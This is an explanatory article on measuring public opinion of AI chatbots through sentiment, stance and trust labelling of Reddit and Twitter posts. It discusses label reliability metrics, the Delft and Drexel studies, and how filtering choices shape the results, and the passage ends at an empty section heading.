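# Measuring public opinion of AI chatbots by sentiment analysis of online forums

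## What sentiment analysis of forum posts is, and why it is applied to chatbots

Sentiment analysis uses software to sort texts by tone, usually into positive, neutral and negative. Researchers can use it to reduce several hundred thousand forum messages, far more than any team could read, to a few percentages that they can compare between products or follow from week to week. Since late 2022, many researchers have applied it to messages about ChatGPT and its competitors, hoping to learn what people think of these products.

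ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are LLM chatbots, products that let people converse with a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce plausible replies to what a user types. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has replaced the model inside it several times while keeping the name, and it also sets the price and usage limits. Someone who complains about "ChatGPT" may mean the model, the price or the limits.

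Much of the recent research draws on Reddit, an American website that had about 121 million daily users in 2025. Reddit is divided into topic forums called subreddits, which have names beginning with "r/" and can be started by any member. Members start threads with posts, reply with comments, and vote posts and comments up or down, which affects how prominently Reddit displays them. Volunteer moderators set each subreddit's rules and delete whatever breaks them. Members go by usernames and don't have to give their real name, age or country. r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI are the obvious places to find opinions of those two products, while r/LocalLLaMA attracts people who run language models on their own computers.

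### Why researchers turn to forums

The usual way to find out what people think is to ask a random sample of the population a set of prepared questions. *From Tweets to Polls* (O’Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010) puts the price of a standard telephone poll of a thousand people at tens of thousands of dollars. Forum posts already exist, written without anyone asking for them, and each one is dated. A researcher with a copy of the archive can gather half a million of them for the cost of storage and some computing time.

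*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a guide to the errors that arise when researchers study people through their online activity, compares this kind of evidence with surveys in detail. People who answer a survey know they are being studied, and some adjust their answers to make a better impression. People who post on a forum usually aren't thinking about being studied, so researchers see what they chose to write for one another. Pollsters have more control, however, because they can word a question so that most people understand it in the same way. A forum post may be a joke, an advertisement or one side of an ongoing argument, and the researcher cannot ask its author which.

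The dates matter especially for chatbots because the products change so often. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, covers 35 model releases by six companies between late 2022 and the end of 2025, nearly one a month. A survey that takes six weeks to prepare may describe a chatbot that its maker has since replaced, whereas posts about a new model appear within hours. An archive also lets a researcher study the weeks before an unforeseen event, when a survey begun afterwards could only ask people to remember how they felt.

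Forums provide plenty of posts about a chatbot when it is in the news, though, and rather few at other times. In the 25 days before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Delft team found 119 posts that mentioned DeepSeek's models and met the conditions for analysis, compared with 2,253 in the 25 days after.

### From questionnaires to Reddit archives

*The Evolution of Sentiment Analysis* (Mäntylä, Graziotin and Kuutila, 2016), a review of 6,996 papers, traces the field back to questionnaire studies in the first half of the twentieth century and to linguists who, in the 1990s, tried to make computers tell subjective sentences from factual ones. These linguists lacked large amounts of opinionated text, which the web then supplied as product and film reviews. Many reviews included the author's own rating, which could serve as a ready-made label. In 2002 Peter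 Turney used online reviews of cars, banks, films and travel destinations to test a program that guessed whether the reviewer recommended the item. It was right 74% of the time on average. Mäntylä and colleagues count 101 papers on the subject up to 2005 and 5,699 up to the end of 2015, by which time researchers had largely moved on from product reviews to Twitter and Facebook.

Twitter also raised the hope that text might supplement opinion polls or even replace them. O'Connor and colleagues took a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 and kept those that contained a chosen keyword, such as "jobs" or "obama". They counted a tweet as positive if it contained any word from a list of about 1,600 positive words, and as negative if it contained any from a list of about 1,200 negative words. They divided the number of positive tweets each day by the number of negative ones, then averaged these daily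 scores over a week or more to smooth out the jumps. The scores followed polls of consumer confidence fairly well but did not follow polls of the 2008 presidential election.

Their word lists caused crude errors. One list included the noun "will" as a positive word, so thousands of tweets were counted as positive because they contained the verb. The team accepted this because they expected errors in single messages to cancel out over a large enough number of them. That is true only if the errors do not lean in one direction, as the team acknowledged in a footnote. Later studies depend on the same condition.

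OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the first studies followed within days. In *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) collected tweets from 5 to 7 December and had 10,732 left after removing duplicates. They first tried a standard software library, but it marked some balanced tweets as negative, so two people read and labelled each of 900 tweets, 100 from every topic the team had identified.

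Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, note that most early studies of general opinion covered between 2 and 41 days. Their data covered six months, to June 2023. They started with 462,980 tweets and kept 314,645 after removing bots, near-copies and unrelated advertisements using the #ChatGPT tag. They then tested three existing programs on 1,000 tweets they had labelled by hand, and used the one that did best. They found more praise than complaint.

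Reddit studies grew in the same way and covered longer periods. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) at Drexel University began with 1,944,899 posts from 39 subreddits and narrowed them to about 230,000 that mentioned generative AI, written between November 2022 and June 2025. The Delft collection has 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits and covers more than three years. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), on the use of AI for mental health, started with 4.7 million posts from 47 subreddits, though most have nothing to do with chatbots. The tools changed too, with both the Delft and Drexel teams using a large language model to label posts according to written instructions.

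### One post, from the forum to the chart

In an invented example, a teacher posts on r/ChatGPT on 12 August 2025, a few days after OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new model called GPT-5. The post is titled "Did ChatGPT get worse this week?" and reads, "It used to be great for planning my lessons. Since the update it forgets what I told it two messages ago, and yesterday I gave up and did them by hand." In the Delft study, this post would go through roughly the following steps.

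The team takes all 849,603 posts from its 20 subreddits in public archives of Reddit, then discards about 181,000 that their authors or the moderators have removed. If a moderator had deleted the teacher's post because there were too many complaints, the study would not include it. The team does not collect comments, so forty replies from people with the same problem would be missing too.

Next, a language model reads the post and uses a list of 189 known models to record which chatbot the post names. For the teacher's post, it can record OpenAI as the company but must leave the version blank, because the teacher never wrote "GPT-5" and the model is instructed not to guess. Removing posts that name no model leaves about 363,500. For the sentiment charts, the team also excludes posts that name several models and posts with no text below the title.

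The language model then labels the post as positive, neutral or negative towards the chatbot. This is narrower than the post's overall tone, since a gloomy post can praise a product. The title alone would be neutral, because under the model's instructions a question is neutral unless it reports an actual experience. The text reports a bad experience but also contains some praise. The model is instructed to label mixed posts by the author's main or current view, so it labels this one negative.

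Three people check the labels by independently labeling a sample of 150 posts. The teacher's post is very unlikely to be in the sample, so probably nobody on the team reads it.

Finally, the team calculates what share of each week's posts about OpenAI's models are negative, positive and neutral, and plots each share as a line. It had 9,106 posts about these models in the 46 days after the GPT-5 release, or about 1,400 a week, so the teacher's post moves the negative line by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Votes are not counted, so a post with two thousand upvotes would move the line by the same amount. The line also doesn't show what the teacher was unhappy about. The team ran a separate analysis of themes for that, in which this post would probably fall under "Performance Decline Perception".

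### How good the labels are

Such a chart depends entirely on its labels, and researchers have a few standard ways of reporting how reliable those labels are. In the basic test, people label a sample of posts by hand, and researchers treat these labels as correct and compare the program's labels with them. The table shows invented results for 200 posts.

| | Program: positive | Program: neutral | Program: negative | Total |
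|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People: positive** | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| **People: neutral** | 15 | 75 | 10 | 100 |
| **People: negative** | 5 | 7 | 48 | 60 |
| **Total** | 50 | 90 | 60 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the program's labels that are right. The program labeled 50 posts positive and people agreed with 30 of those labels, so its precision for positive posts is 30/50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the true cases that the program found. People labeled 40 posts positive and the program found 30 of them, so its recall for positive posts is 30/40, or 0.75.

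Either number is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A program that called all 200 posts positive would have a perfect recall of 1 and a precision of only 0.20. Researchers therefore combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the positive posts in the table, F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67. It is 0.80 for negative posts and 0.79 for neutral posts. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so the program that calls everything positive gets 0.33, where an ordinary average would give it 0.60.

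Papers often report a single average of these scores, weighted by class size, which here is 0.77. This average can hide a weak class. The Delft team reports a weighted F1 of 0.82, but the program's precision for positive posts was 0.65, meaning that human readers gave a different label to about a third of the test posts it called positive.

The human readers may disagree among themselves, of course. Suppose that the columns of the table belonged to a second person instead of a program. The two people would agree on 30 + 75 + 48 = 153 posts, or 76.5%. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who labelled at random, but used each label as often as these two did, would still agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 36.5% of the posts. Kappa, a common measure of annotator agreement, is the share of the remaining distance that the two people actually covered:

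kappa = (0.765 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both work for more than two people, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. The three Delft readers reached an alpha of 0.71. In the Drexel study, five people judged whether each post expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. Their average agreement was 77%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42.

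### Claims about posts and claims about the public

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that 38% of the posts they analysed were negative and 20% were positive. To support these figures, a team needs reliable labels and a clear account of which posts it collected and which it left out. Nothing described so far supports the claim that 38% of people are unhappy with chatbots, because most people who use a chatbot never post about it, and some of those who do post every day, with each post counted separately. The Delft team expects Reddit's chatbot forums to attract more technical and earlier users than the population at large, and it explicitly limits its findings to those communities.

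Sen and colleagues use two terms from survey research for the errors that can occur in such a study. Measurement errors occur in inferring opinions from text, as when a program misses a joke. Representation errors occur in generalizing from the people on the platform to the population the researcher wants to describe. Better labelling reduces only measurement errors. More posts from the same sort of people do not correct representation errors; they only make the estimate of those people's opinions more precise.

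On Reddit, negative posts about Anthropic's Claude models fell from 49% to 27% of the total between late 2023 and late 2025, while positive posts rose. Yet in *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of app-store reviews, Claude had the largest negative share of the chatbots compared, at 47.7%. Both figures can be right, because people who review a phone app and people who join r/ClaudeAI are likely to be different people with different reasons for writing. Neither group was sampled to represent the public.

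A team that wants to make the larger claim needs evidence from outside the forum. It could compare its results with a survey of a random sample from the same months, or find out who wrote the posts and correct for the groups that are missing. The survey is usually more realistic, because Reddit does not require members to state their age or country.

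## Deciding whether to measure tone, stance or trust

Before labeling any text, a research team has to decide what a label such as "negative" means. It could mean that the text sounds unhappy, that the author is against a particular chatbot, or something narrower, such as that the author doesn't trust the chatbot's answers. Researchers have used the word "sentiment" for most of these, and choosing a different meaning can reverse a result.

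### Tone and stance

Sentiment, strictly speaking, is the tone of a text, whatever the text is about. Stance is the author's position for or against a particular target. In a film review the two nearly always agree, because a review's purpose is to judge the film. They agree less reliably in forum posts about chatbots.

| Invented post | Tone | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| "They switched off my old model last night and I could cry. Nothing else ever got my stories." | Negative | For the old model, against the company's decision |
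| "Cancelled ChatGPT, moved to Claude, and I'm having my best week of coding in years!" | Positive | Against ChatGPT, for Claude |
| "We let the ChatGPT licences lapse in March and bought Gemini ones." | Neutral | Probably against ChatGPT and for Gemini |

The first author is miserable because she liked the old model so much, but a program that measures tone would count her post as negative. If a company retired a popular model, many posts like hers would lower that model's score while its users were showing how attached to it they were. The second author is delighted to be leaving ChatGPT, so his post would raise its tone score.

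Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, a survey of the research, set out the difference as three labelling tasks:

Sentiment(T) = positive, negative or neutral

Sentiment(T | G) = positive, negative or neutral

Stance(T, U | G) = favour, against or none

Judging the overall tone of a text requires no target, since anyone can tell that "I am happy" is positive. Judging its tone towards a target, such as a chatbot, still depends mainly on the wording. To detect stance, a researcher works out where the author stands on the target, and may rely partly on evidence outside the text, such as whose messages the author reposts.

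The second and third tasks can give different answers. In one tweet from the survey, someone is sad that Hillary Clinton lost the presidential election. Aldayel and Magdy label the tweet's tone towards Clinton as negative and its stance as supportive.

The post about the lost model raises the same problem for a chatbot study. The Delft team's labels avoid the crudest errors because they record attitude towards the chatbot. They may still mislabel the grieving author's post, depending on how the labelling program interprets "towards". A team can remove that doubt by including a similar post in the instructions, with the correct label.

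### How often the two disagree

Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, presented the first collection of tweets that people had labelled for both tone and stance. They found that knowing a tweet's tone helps a program work out its stance but isn't enough by itself.

Aldayel and Magdy later counted how often tone and stance disagreed in 4,063 of these tweets, which concern atheism, climate change, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. Only about 35% of the tweets that favoured their target were positive in tone. On atheism, 60% of the tweets sounded positive while 63% opposed it, so a researcher who judged opinion by tone would have reported the opposite of the majority view. The relationship between tone and stance had a Cramér's V of 0.12, on a scale from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for a perfect match.

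In an earlier paper, *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2019) examined a second set of texts, 6,324 replies on four disputed subjects, including immigration and LGBTQ issues. Five people labelled each reply while viewing the original tweet. Of the replies that supported their target, 54% were negative in tone. People often support something by attacking its opponents. Among the LGBTQ replies, 30% sounded negative but only 7% took an opposing position.

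*Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025), by contrast, reports a strong correlation between tone and stance, partly from the same five-topic tweets. It agrees with Aldayel and Magdy that tweets against a target are mostly negative. But Aldayel and Magdy find that tweets in favour are mostly negative too, so a negative tone does little to distinguish the two sides. The 2025 paper also covers a second collection of political tweets, P-Stance, in which supporters tended to sound positive, so the correlation looks real there.

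How well tone indicates stance therefore varies with the subject, and two political scientists have measured the error that comes from substituting one for the other. They first studied tweets about the Women's March, the protests that followed Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. An earlier team had scored these tweets with a lexicon method and treated a positive score as approval. The political scientists labelled 20,000 of the tweets by hand for both tone and stance and trained a classifier on the stance labels. Approval was so widespread that even a tweet in negative language was more likely to support the march than to oppose it. The lexicon method had correctly found more approval than opposition but had misjudged the size of the gap.

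Their second test used 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Trump. The survey had asked people what in American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried, so the tone label came from the question and the stance label came from each person's separate rating of Trump. The correlation between tone and stance was 0.51. A classifier fine-tuned on tone labels reached an F1 of 0.875 on tone but only 0.724 on stance. The same kind of classifier trained on stance labels reached 0.854 on stance.

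Tone was the poorest guide to stance in the third test, which used hand-labelled tweets about the 2018 Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. The hearings made both sides angry, and the correlation between tone and stance was 0.03. The best tone classifier scored 0.954 at classifying tone, but none of the tone methods did much better than guessing at telling Kavanaugh's supporters from his opponents. A researcher who relied on them would have concluded that liberals and conservatives disliked him about equally. More sophisticated software didn't help, because it was trained to detect tone rather than stance.

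Tone probably matches stance less closely in posts about chatbots than in film reviews, but more closely than in posts about the Kavanaugh hearings. Many chatbot posts describe using a product, as a review does. Others are about a company's decisions, cheating in schools or somebody's job, and any anger in them may have nothing to do with whether the author likes the chatbot.

### Several chatbots in one post

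A single label also fails when a post compares products. Suppose someone writes that Claude produces cleaner code than ChatGPT but runs into its usage limit by noon, and that Gemini is hopeless at both. This post needs a label for each product, roughly "mixed" for Claude, "mildly against" for ChatGPT and "against" for Gemini.

Researchers met this problem earlier in elections. Aldayel and Magdy describe a collection of 4,455 tweets about the 2016 American election, built for training a program to identify an author's position on two candidates together. The method uses the fact that support for one candidate normally implies opposition to the other. This doesn't work for chatbots, because a person can pay for two of them, use one for code and the other for pictures, and like both. A labeller has to judge each target from what the author wrote about it, and should use "none" for a chatbot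 that the author only mentions.

Labelling by target also changes how percentages are calculated. If 70 of 100 posts name one chatbot and 30 name two, the team has 130 labels and should calculate each chatbot's percentages from that chatbot's labels. The team could instead leave out posts that name several models, as the Delft team did for its sentiment charts. This simplifies counting but discards the posts in which people say most directly which product they prefer.

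### What "neutral" mixes together

The neutral label is often the least informative of the three because it covers very different posts. One person asks how to export a conversation, another links to an article about a new model without comment, a third says the chatbot is wonderful for poems and useless for sums, and a fourth mentions using it now and then without giving an opinion. Only the third expresses a view, which is strongly positive about one use and strongly negative about another.

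This matters most when the neutral share changes. If it rises in the week of a release, people may have become less opinionated, or the forum may have filled up with links to the announcement. Comparing forums raises the same problem, because question-and-answer forums will look calm next to forums where people go to argue. Written rules reduce the confusion but don't remove it. The Delft rule classifies mixed posts by the author's main or current view, and the poems-and-sums post could still fall into any of the three classes.

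The political scientists gave the people labelling their tweets no neutral option because nearly every tweet took a side. Two labellers who rated the same 211 Women's March tweets for tone agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.75. On a forum full of questions and links, the lack of a neutral option would force labellers to invent opinions. A team can instead ask first whether a post expresses any opinion of the target and, if it does, whether that opinion is favourable, unfavourable or mixed. This takes an extra decision, but the team can then report how many posts held an opinion and which way those opinions leaned.

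### Trust and distrust: the Drexel study

Pessianzadeh and colleagues judged whether each Reddit post expressed trust in generative AI, rather than scoring it from positive to negative. They define trust as a willingness to rely on a system despite uncertainty, with positive expectations of its reliability, competence and intentions. They define distrust as active suspicion and treat it as a separate attitude rather than a lack of trust. Rahman, Chew and Khandakar reviewed work on generative AI in education and found that it often leaves distrust underdeveloped or reduces it to low trust.

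Measuring trust and distrust separately makes sense for chatbots, because a person may rely on one every day for recipes while suspecting its maker of misusing the conversations. On a single scale, a post expressing both attitudes would fall in the middle, as would a post expressing neither. The Drexel team's "both" label is meant to distinguish the two.

They also wanted to know which aspects of a system people trusted or distrusted. They gathered 37 candidate aspects, or dimensions, from earlier research. Four people tried these out on 100 posts and, over several rounds of discussion, cut them to six dimensions of trust and seven of distrust. The table shows how many posts in the full collection the team's language models assigned to each dimension. A post can have several.

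| What it concerns | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it can do the task | Competence: 70,851 | Incompetence: 42,312 |
| Accuracy and consistency | Reliability: 48,011 | Unreliability: 56,257 |
| Earlier experience with such tools | Familiarity: 57,496 | Unfamiliarity: 24,469 |
| Openness about how it works and uses data | Transparency: 35,514 | Opaqueness: 24,407 |
| Ethical principles the user accepts | Integrity: 8,480 | Dishonesty: 17,631 |
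| Good or harmful intentions | Benevolence: 21,887 | Malevolence: 10,303 |
| Misleading or made-up answers | | Deception: 23,478 |

Competence appears in about 95% of the posts that expressed trust, so it does little to distinguish between them. The more abstract dimensions are measured less reliably. In the hand-labelled sample, 82 posts count as mentioning transparency if more than half of the labellers must have chosen it, and 649 if one labeller is enough. The team picked its language models by how well they matched the looser standard, which probably inflates the 35,514.

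For the hand labelling, the team recruited American English speakers through Prolific, a paid research website, and kept only those who passed three attention checks. Each person labelled 50 posts, and five people labelled each post. Besides the main label and the dimensions, the labellers chose who was doing the trusting from ten groups, such as software developers or the general public, and the main reason for it from six options. The most common reason by far was personal experience with AI. The labellers did not label tone, so these data can't show how often trusting posts were also cheerful.

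The paper's working definition of trust is close to satisfaction. Its instructions to the labellers describe trust as a belief in the technology's reliability, competence or integrity that leads to positive expectations. They leave out willingness to rely on the technology despite the risk, which is the demanding part of the academic definition. One of the paper's two sample posts for trust is by a student who finds it much easier to learn physics from a summary made with ChatGPT. Both sample posts for distrust complain that GPT-4 has suddenly got worse. A sentiment labeller would readily call the first post positive and the other two negative.

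### The label shares and how they moved

Pessianzadeh and colleagues published the final version in July 2026, with 230,576 posts. Of these, 41% expressed neither trust nor distrust, 31% trust, 26% distrust and 1% both. The first preprint, from 2025, had 197,618 posts. It reported a kappa of 0.33 and average agreement of 70% among the labellers, which rose to 0.42 and 77% after revision.

Trust is modestly more common than distrust, at 54% of the posts that expressed only one of the two. The very small share for "both" may be unreliable, because in the test sample the language model that labelled the full collection found only 15% of the posts that people had put in that class. Even with perfect labels, single posts are a poor place to look for mixed feelings, since someone may express trust in one post and distrust in another. The team's case for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes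 rests more on earlier psychology research than on these counts.

In most months, roughly 30 to 35% of posts expressed trust and 20 to 30% expressed distrust. Trust rose in mid-2023, after OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 came out, and distrust jumped around OpenAI's developer conference that November. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, an article about the research, describes the rises in trust around releases in 2023 as modest. With only one figure a month, it is hard to tell whether a release or something else that month caused a rise.

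Trends in trust are also hard to interpret because people may change what they mean by the word. *The Evolving Meaning of Trust and Risk in Reddit Discourse about ChatGPT*, an earlier Drexel project by Gefen, Jabbari and colleagues, tracked which terms were associated with "trust" on Reddit over time. At first they were the usual concerns about new technology, such as privacy and security. Later, vulnerability, justice and fairness became more prominent. In the larger study, however, integrity stayed marginal throughout. Perhaps people who use the word "trust" have moved on to social questions, while most posts that labellers mark as trusting never use the word and are about whether the chatbot works.

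### What low agreement says about trust

The 77% needs some care. Among the 2,227 posts the team kept, 877 had three of the five labellers on the same side, 800 had four and 550 had all five. The average share who chose the winning label is then

(877 × 0.6 + 800 × 0.8 + 550 × 1) / 2,227 = 0.77

which is the reported figure. Because the team discarded posts without a majority, this average could never have been below 60%. A stricter question is how often two labellers, picked at random, gave the same answer. In a four-to-one split, six of the ten possible pairs agree. In a three-to-two split four do, and if the two dissenters also disagree with each other, only three. Over all the posts this comes to between 58% and 62%.

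The posts may also have been easier to label than usual. The abstract describes the sample as representative, but according to the appendix, the team first ran two language models over 5,000 posts and kept those that both models labelled trust, distrust or both. It then drew a sample with 40% trust, 40% distrust and 20% neither. This gave it enough examples of each attitude, but a post on which two models agree is probably clearer than most, so the labellers might well have agreed less on a random sample.

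Careless labelling could explain some of the disagreement, though the attention checks make it less likely to explain most of it. Seventy percent of the labellers also said they trusted chatbots somewhat or fully, and the team didn't report whether this group read posts differently from the rest.

The language model's errors are a better clue. When the team compared its labels with the majority labels on the test sample, it listed 85 mistakes. In 62 of them, the model confused "neither" with trust or distrust, and in only nine did it confuse trust with distrust. Although these are a program's mistakes rather than disagreements between people, they suggest that readers can tell trust from distrust much more easily than they can tell whether a post expresses either. When a student says that ChatGPT made a good physics summary, for example, readers can't tell whether she trusts it or checked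 every line against the textbook.

The 54-to-46 split between trust and distrust is probably more reliable than the claim that 31% of posts express trust, which depends on where the labellers drew the line. Reliability also varies among the dimensions of trust. Labellers chose competence and unreliability often and fairly consistently, and language models did well on them, but the models did badly on integrity and transparency, which labellers rarely chose. Pessianzadeh and colleagues argue that such disagreement often reflects real differences of interpretation, and they are probably right, but their method discards much of it by counting a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. If three of five labellers thought a post expressed trust, counting it as 0.6 of a trusting post would preserve the uncertainty without extra labelling.

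The readers in the Delft study agreed more closely, with an alpha of 0.71. They chose from three labels instead of four and weren't crowdworkers, which explains part of the gap. The concept surely explains some of it too, since trust is a state of mind about the future and the evidence in a post is usually about the past.

### Choosing the measure

A team can choose most reliably by writing down the sentence it hopes to publish. If the sentence is about the mood of a forum ("r/ChatGPT was angrier in August than in July"), measuring tone is enough, and a simple method may be good enough. If it is about opinions of a product ("posters prefer Claude to ChatGPT for coding"), the team needs to measure stance, with a separate label for each product. If it is about relying on a chatbot's answers, the team needs to measure trust, using a codebook with worked examples and at least five labellers per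 post, and should expect the labellers to disagree. A sentence about what people do, such as whether they check a chatbot's medical advice before following it, requires a survey or usage records, because posts seldom contain this information.

The team can test its choice of measure before spending much money. It labels a random sample of a few hundred posts twice, once for the quantity it wants to report, such as stance, and once for the cheaper substitute, such as tone, and compares the labels in a table. This takes a few days. If the labels nearly always match, the team can use the substitute for that forum and period. If a fifth of the posts that sound negative turn out to favour the chatbot, the team can write the instructions for the full collection to account for that.

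## Collecting the posts

After a team decides what to measure, it has to choose which posts to analyze, and most of that work is discarding posts. Some of the final charts in the Delft study are based on fewer than a quarter of the posts it began with.

| Stage of the Delft study | Posts left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| All posts in 20 subreddits, October 2022 to December 2025 | 849,603 | 100% |
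| Without removed or deleted posts | 668,063 | 79% |
| Without posts that name no known model | 363,546 | 43% |
| Without bare links and posts that name several models | 185,181 | 22% |

Another team could have made each of these cuts differently. The removed posts tend to differ from the ones that remain, so each cut can change the result.

### Which forums

Rahimzadeh and colleagues took the companies listed on LLM Arena, a public ranking of language models, on 28 November 2025 and kept those whose chatbots anyone can use. They searched Reddit for the company and product names and picked out the relevant forums by hand. Nine companies had at least one forum. Three Chinese companies, Baidu, Zhipu AI and Meituan, had none and were excluded. The procedure is easy to repeat, but the resulting list has no forum for Microsoft's Copilot or for companion apps such as Replika.

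r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI supplied 455,045 posts, or 68.1% of the corpus, while the three forums about Anthropic supplied 6.5%. Among posts that name a model, about 70% name one of OpenAI's and 12% name one of Anthropic's. Any figure for chatbots as a whole therefore mostly reflects posts about OpenAI. If OpenAI's negative share rose by ten percentage points, the overall share would rise by about seven, while the same rise for Anthropic would add about one. Reporting each company separately avoids this problem.

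A forum's name is also a poor guide to what its members discuss. r/LocalLLaMA is named after Meta's Llama models, so the Delft team filed its posts under Meta, which gave Meta 68,282 posts. Yet only 14,418 posts in the corpus mention a Meta model. Alibaba's one forum supplied 976 posts, but 7,209 posts mention an Alibaba model, and many of those probably come from r/LocalLLaMA. r/Bard dates from 2009 and r/Claude from 2013, before the chatbots existed, so their early posts must be about something else.

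Product forums attract fans of a chatbot and people with a problem who want help or an audience. Someone who uses the chatbot twice a week and finds it adequate has little reason to visit. The balance between fans and dissatisfied customers can also differ between products, so a difference in sentiment between r/ClaudeAI and r/ChatGPT may partly reflect who joins each forum.

General forums include people who discuss chatbots but don't belong to a forum about one. Pessianzadeh and colleagues inspected about 90 subreddits and chose 39, including r/technology, r/Futurology and r/Entrepreneur. Their 2025 preprint lists r/Claude (188 posts) and r/Anthropic (2,058 posts) but not r/ClaudeAI, so opinions of Claude count for much less in the Drexel totals than in the Delft ones.

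### Which search terms

Most posts on a general forum have nothing to do with chatbots, so researchers need a way to find the ones that do. The Drexel team kept posts that contained at least one of about thirty terms, including "ChatGPT", "LLM", "Gemini", "Replika" and "AI apocalypse". It also dropped posts with no text below the title, posts of fewer than five words, and posts whose text or author Reddit showed as removed or deleted. In the preprint, 197,618 of 1,944,899 posts, about one in ten, passed these filters, but the share removed varied greatly between forums.

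| Subreddit | Posts collected | Posts kept, before the five-word rule | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/LocalLLaMA | 70,812 | 21,316 | 30% |
| r/ChatGPT | 402,353 | 109,490 | 27% |
| r/replika | 52,756 | 9,693 | 18% |
| r/Entrepreneur | 193,635 | 2,458 | 1.3% |
| r/midjourney | 147,076 | 860 | 0.6% |
| r/technology | 128,322 | 11 | 0.01% |

The rule against empty posts removed almost everything from r/technology, the forum whose members are closest to ordinary news readers. They mostly post links to news articles, and a bare link has no text below its title. The search terms can't be the reason for the low count in the last row, because far more than eleven posts there must have mentioned ChatGPT in two and a half years. The rule was sensible, since empty posts contain little to label. It probably also explains part of the loss on r/ChatGPT, where many posts are screenshots.

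Keyword searches collect some irrelevant posts and miss some relevant ones. "Gemini" is also a star sign, "Claude" is a first name, and an LLM is a law degree. Such false matches are rare on a forum about AI but may not be on r/Entrepreneur. The Drexel list misses posts that mention only "Grok", "Copilot" or "Sonnet" (one of Anthropic's models), as well as posts on r/ChatGPT that don't name the product, such as "it's down again". Missing posts that don't name a product probably skews the sample, because short complaints by regular members are less likely to contain a name than long comparisons of several products.

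A team can estimate how much it misses by reading some of what it threw away. Suppose a filter keeps 20,000 of 100,000 posts, and 90% of those it keeps are really about chatbots. The team reads 200 of the discarded posts at random and finds that 30 of them, or 15%, are about chatbots too. Then

relevant posts kept = 0.90 × 20,000 = 18,000

relevant posts missed ≈ 0.15 × 80,000 = 12,000

recall ≈ 18,000 / (18,000 + 12,000) = 0.60

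The filter missed four in ten relevant posts. The team should also label the 30 missed posts it found, to see whether they are more negative than the posts the filter kept.

### Using a language model to find the names

The Delft team had its language model read every post and compare it with the list of 189 known models, so it used no search terms. The team drew up the list from the 250 highest entries on LLM Arena and arranged it in a hierarchy of company, family, generation and tier. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, becomes Anthropic, Claude, Claude 4.1, Opus. The team instructed the language model to record only explicit mentions, but allowed it to accept common misspellings where the context made them clear. It also told the model to ignore a bare company name unless the author of the post used it as the name of a model.

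This produced about 507,000 mentions. The team discarded 2,100 that were not on the list. These either named other products, such as the image generator Midjourney, or had been made up by the language model. The remaining 505,250 mentions come from 363,546 posts, so 46% of the corpus names no model. OpenAI's own forums, r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, supplied 455,045 posts, but only 252,719 posts in the whole corpus name an OpenAI model. At least 202,000 posts from those two forums were therefore dropped at this stage.

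The names that remain are often vague. In 41.5% of mentions the program could identify only the company, and in another 28.8% only the company and model family. About 21% also specified the generation, and 7.6% gave the complete name. In seven mentions out of ten, then, it is impossible to tell whether someone was complaining about GPT-4o or GPT-5, so a chart of opinion around a release has to follow posts about a company's models in general.

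To check the program, one member of the team read 397 randomly chosen posts without seeing its output and found 601 mentions. The program had extracted 501 of these (83%) in exactly the same words. The others may include names it missed and names it cut off at a different word. For the mentions it extracted, its F1 score was 1.00 for the company, 0.956 for the family, 0.967 for the generation and 0.976 for the tier.

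Those scores are high, but they measure only how well the program sorted names it had already found. They are weighted averages, so common models dominate them. For the generation, the paper gives a precision of 0.763 and an F1 of 0.967. The two can't be weighted the same way, because a precision of 0.763 would keep the F1 below 0.87. The precision is probably an unweighted average over the generations, which would mean the program does worse on rarely mentioned ones. One person made the reference labels, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed on them.

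Missed names are a particular problem in posts that compare products. If someone writes that Claude is much better than "the Google one", the program should record only Claude, because "the Google one" isn't an explicit mention. The post is then treated as being about one model and included in the sentiment charts.

### Posts or comments

Both large 2026 studies collected posts but not comments, which contain most of the writing. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how Google's search results treat Reddit, counted 36 million posts and 254 million comments on the whole site in January 2023, or about seven comments for every post.

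Posts are easier to analyse than comments because they usually make sense alone. A comment such as "same here" or "skill issue" can't be interpreted without the message above it, so labellers need to see the thread as well. Including comments also multiplies the amount of text to label. But people who start threads are a smaller and probably more motivated group than those who reply, and researchers who collect only posts can't tell whether the replies to a complaint supported or rejected it.

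A team that can't label every comment could label each post and a random sample of perhaps five comments from its thread, then check whether the comments tend to share the post's sentiment.

### Which dates, and where old posts come from

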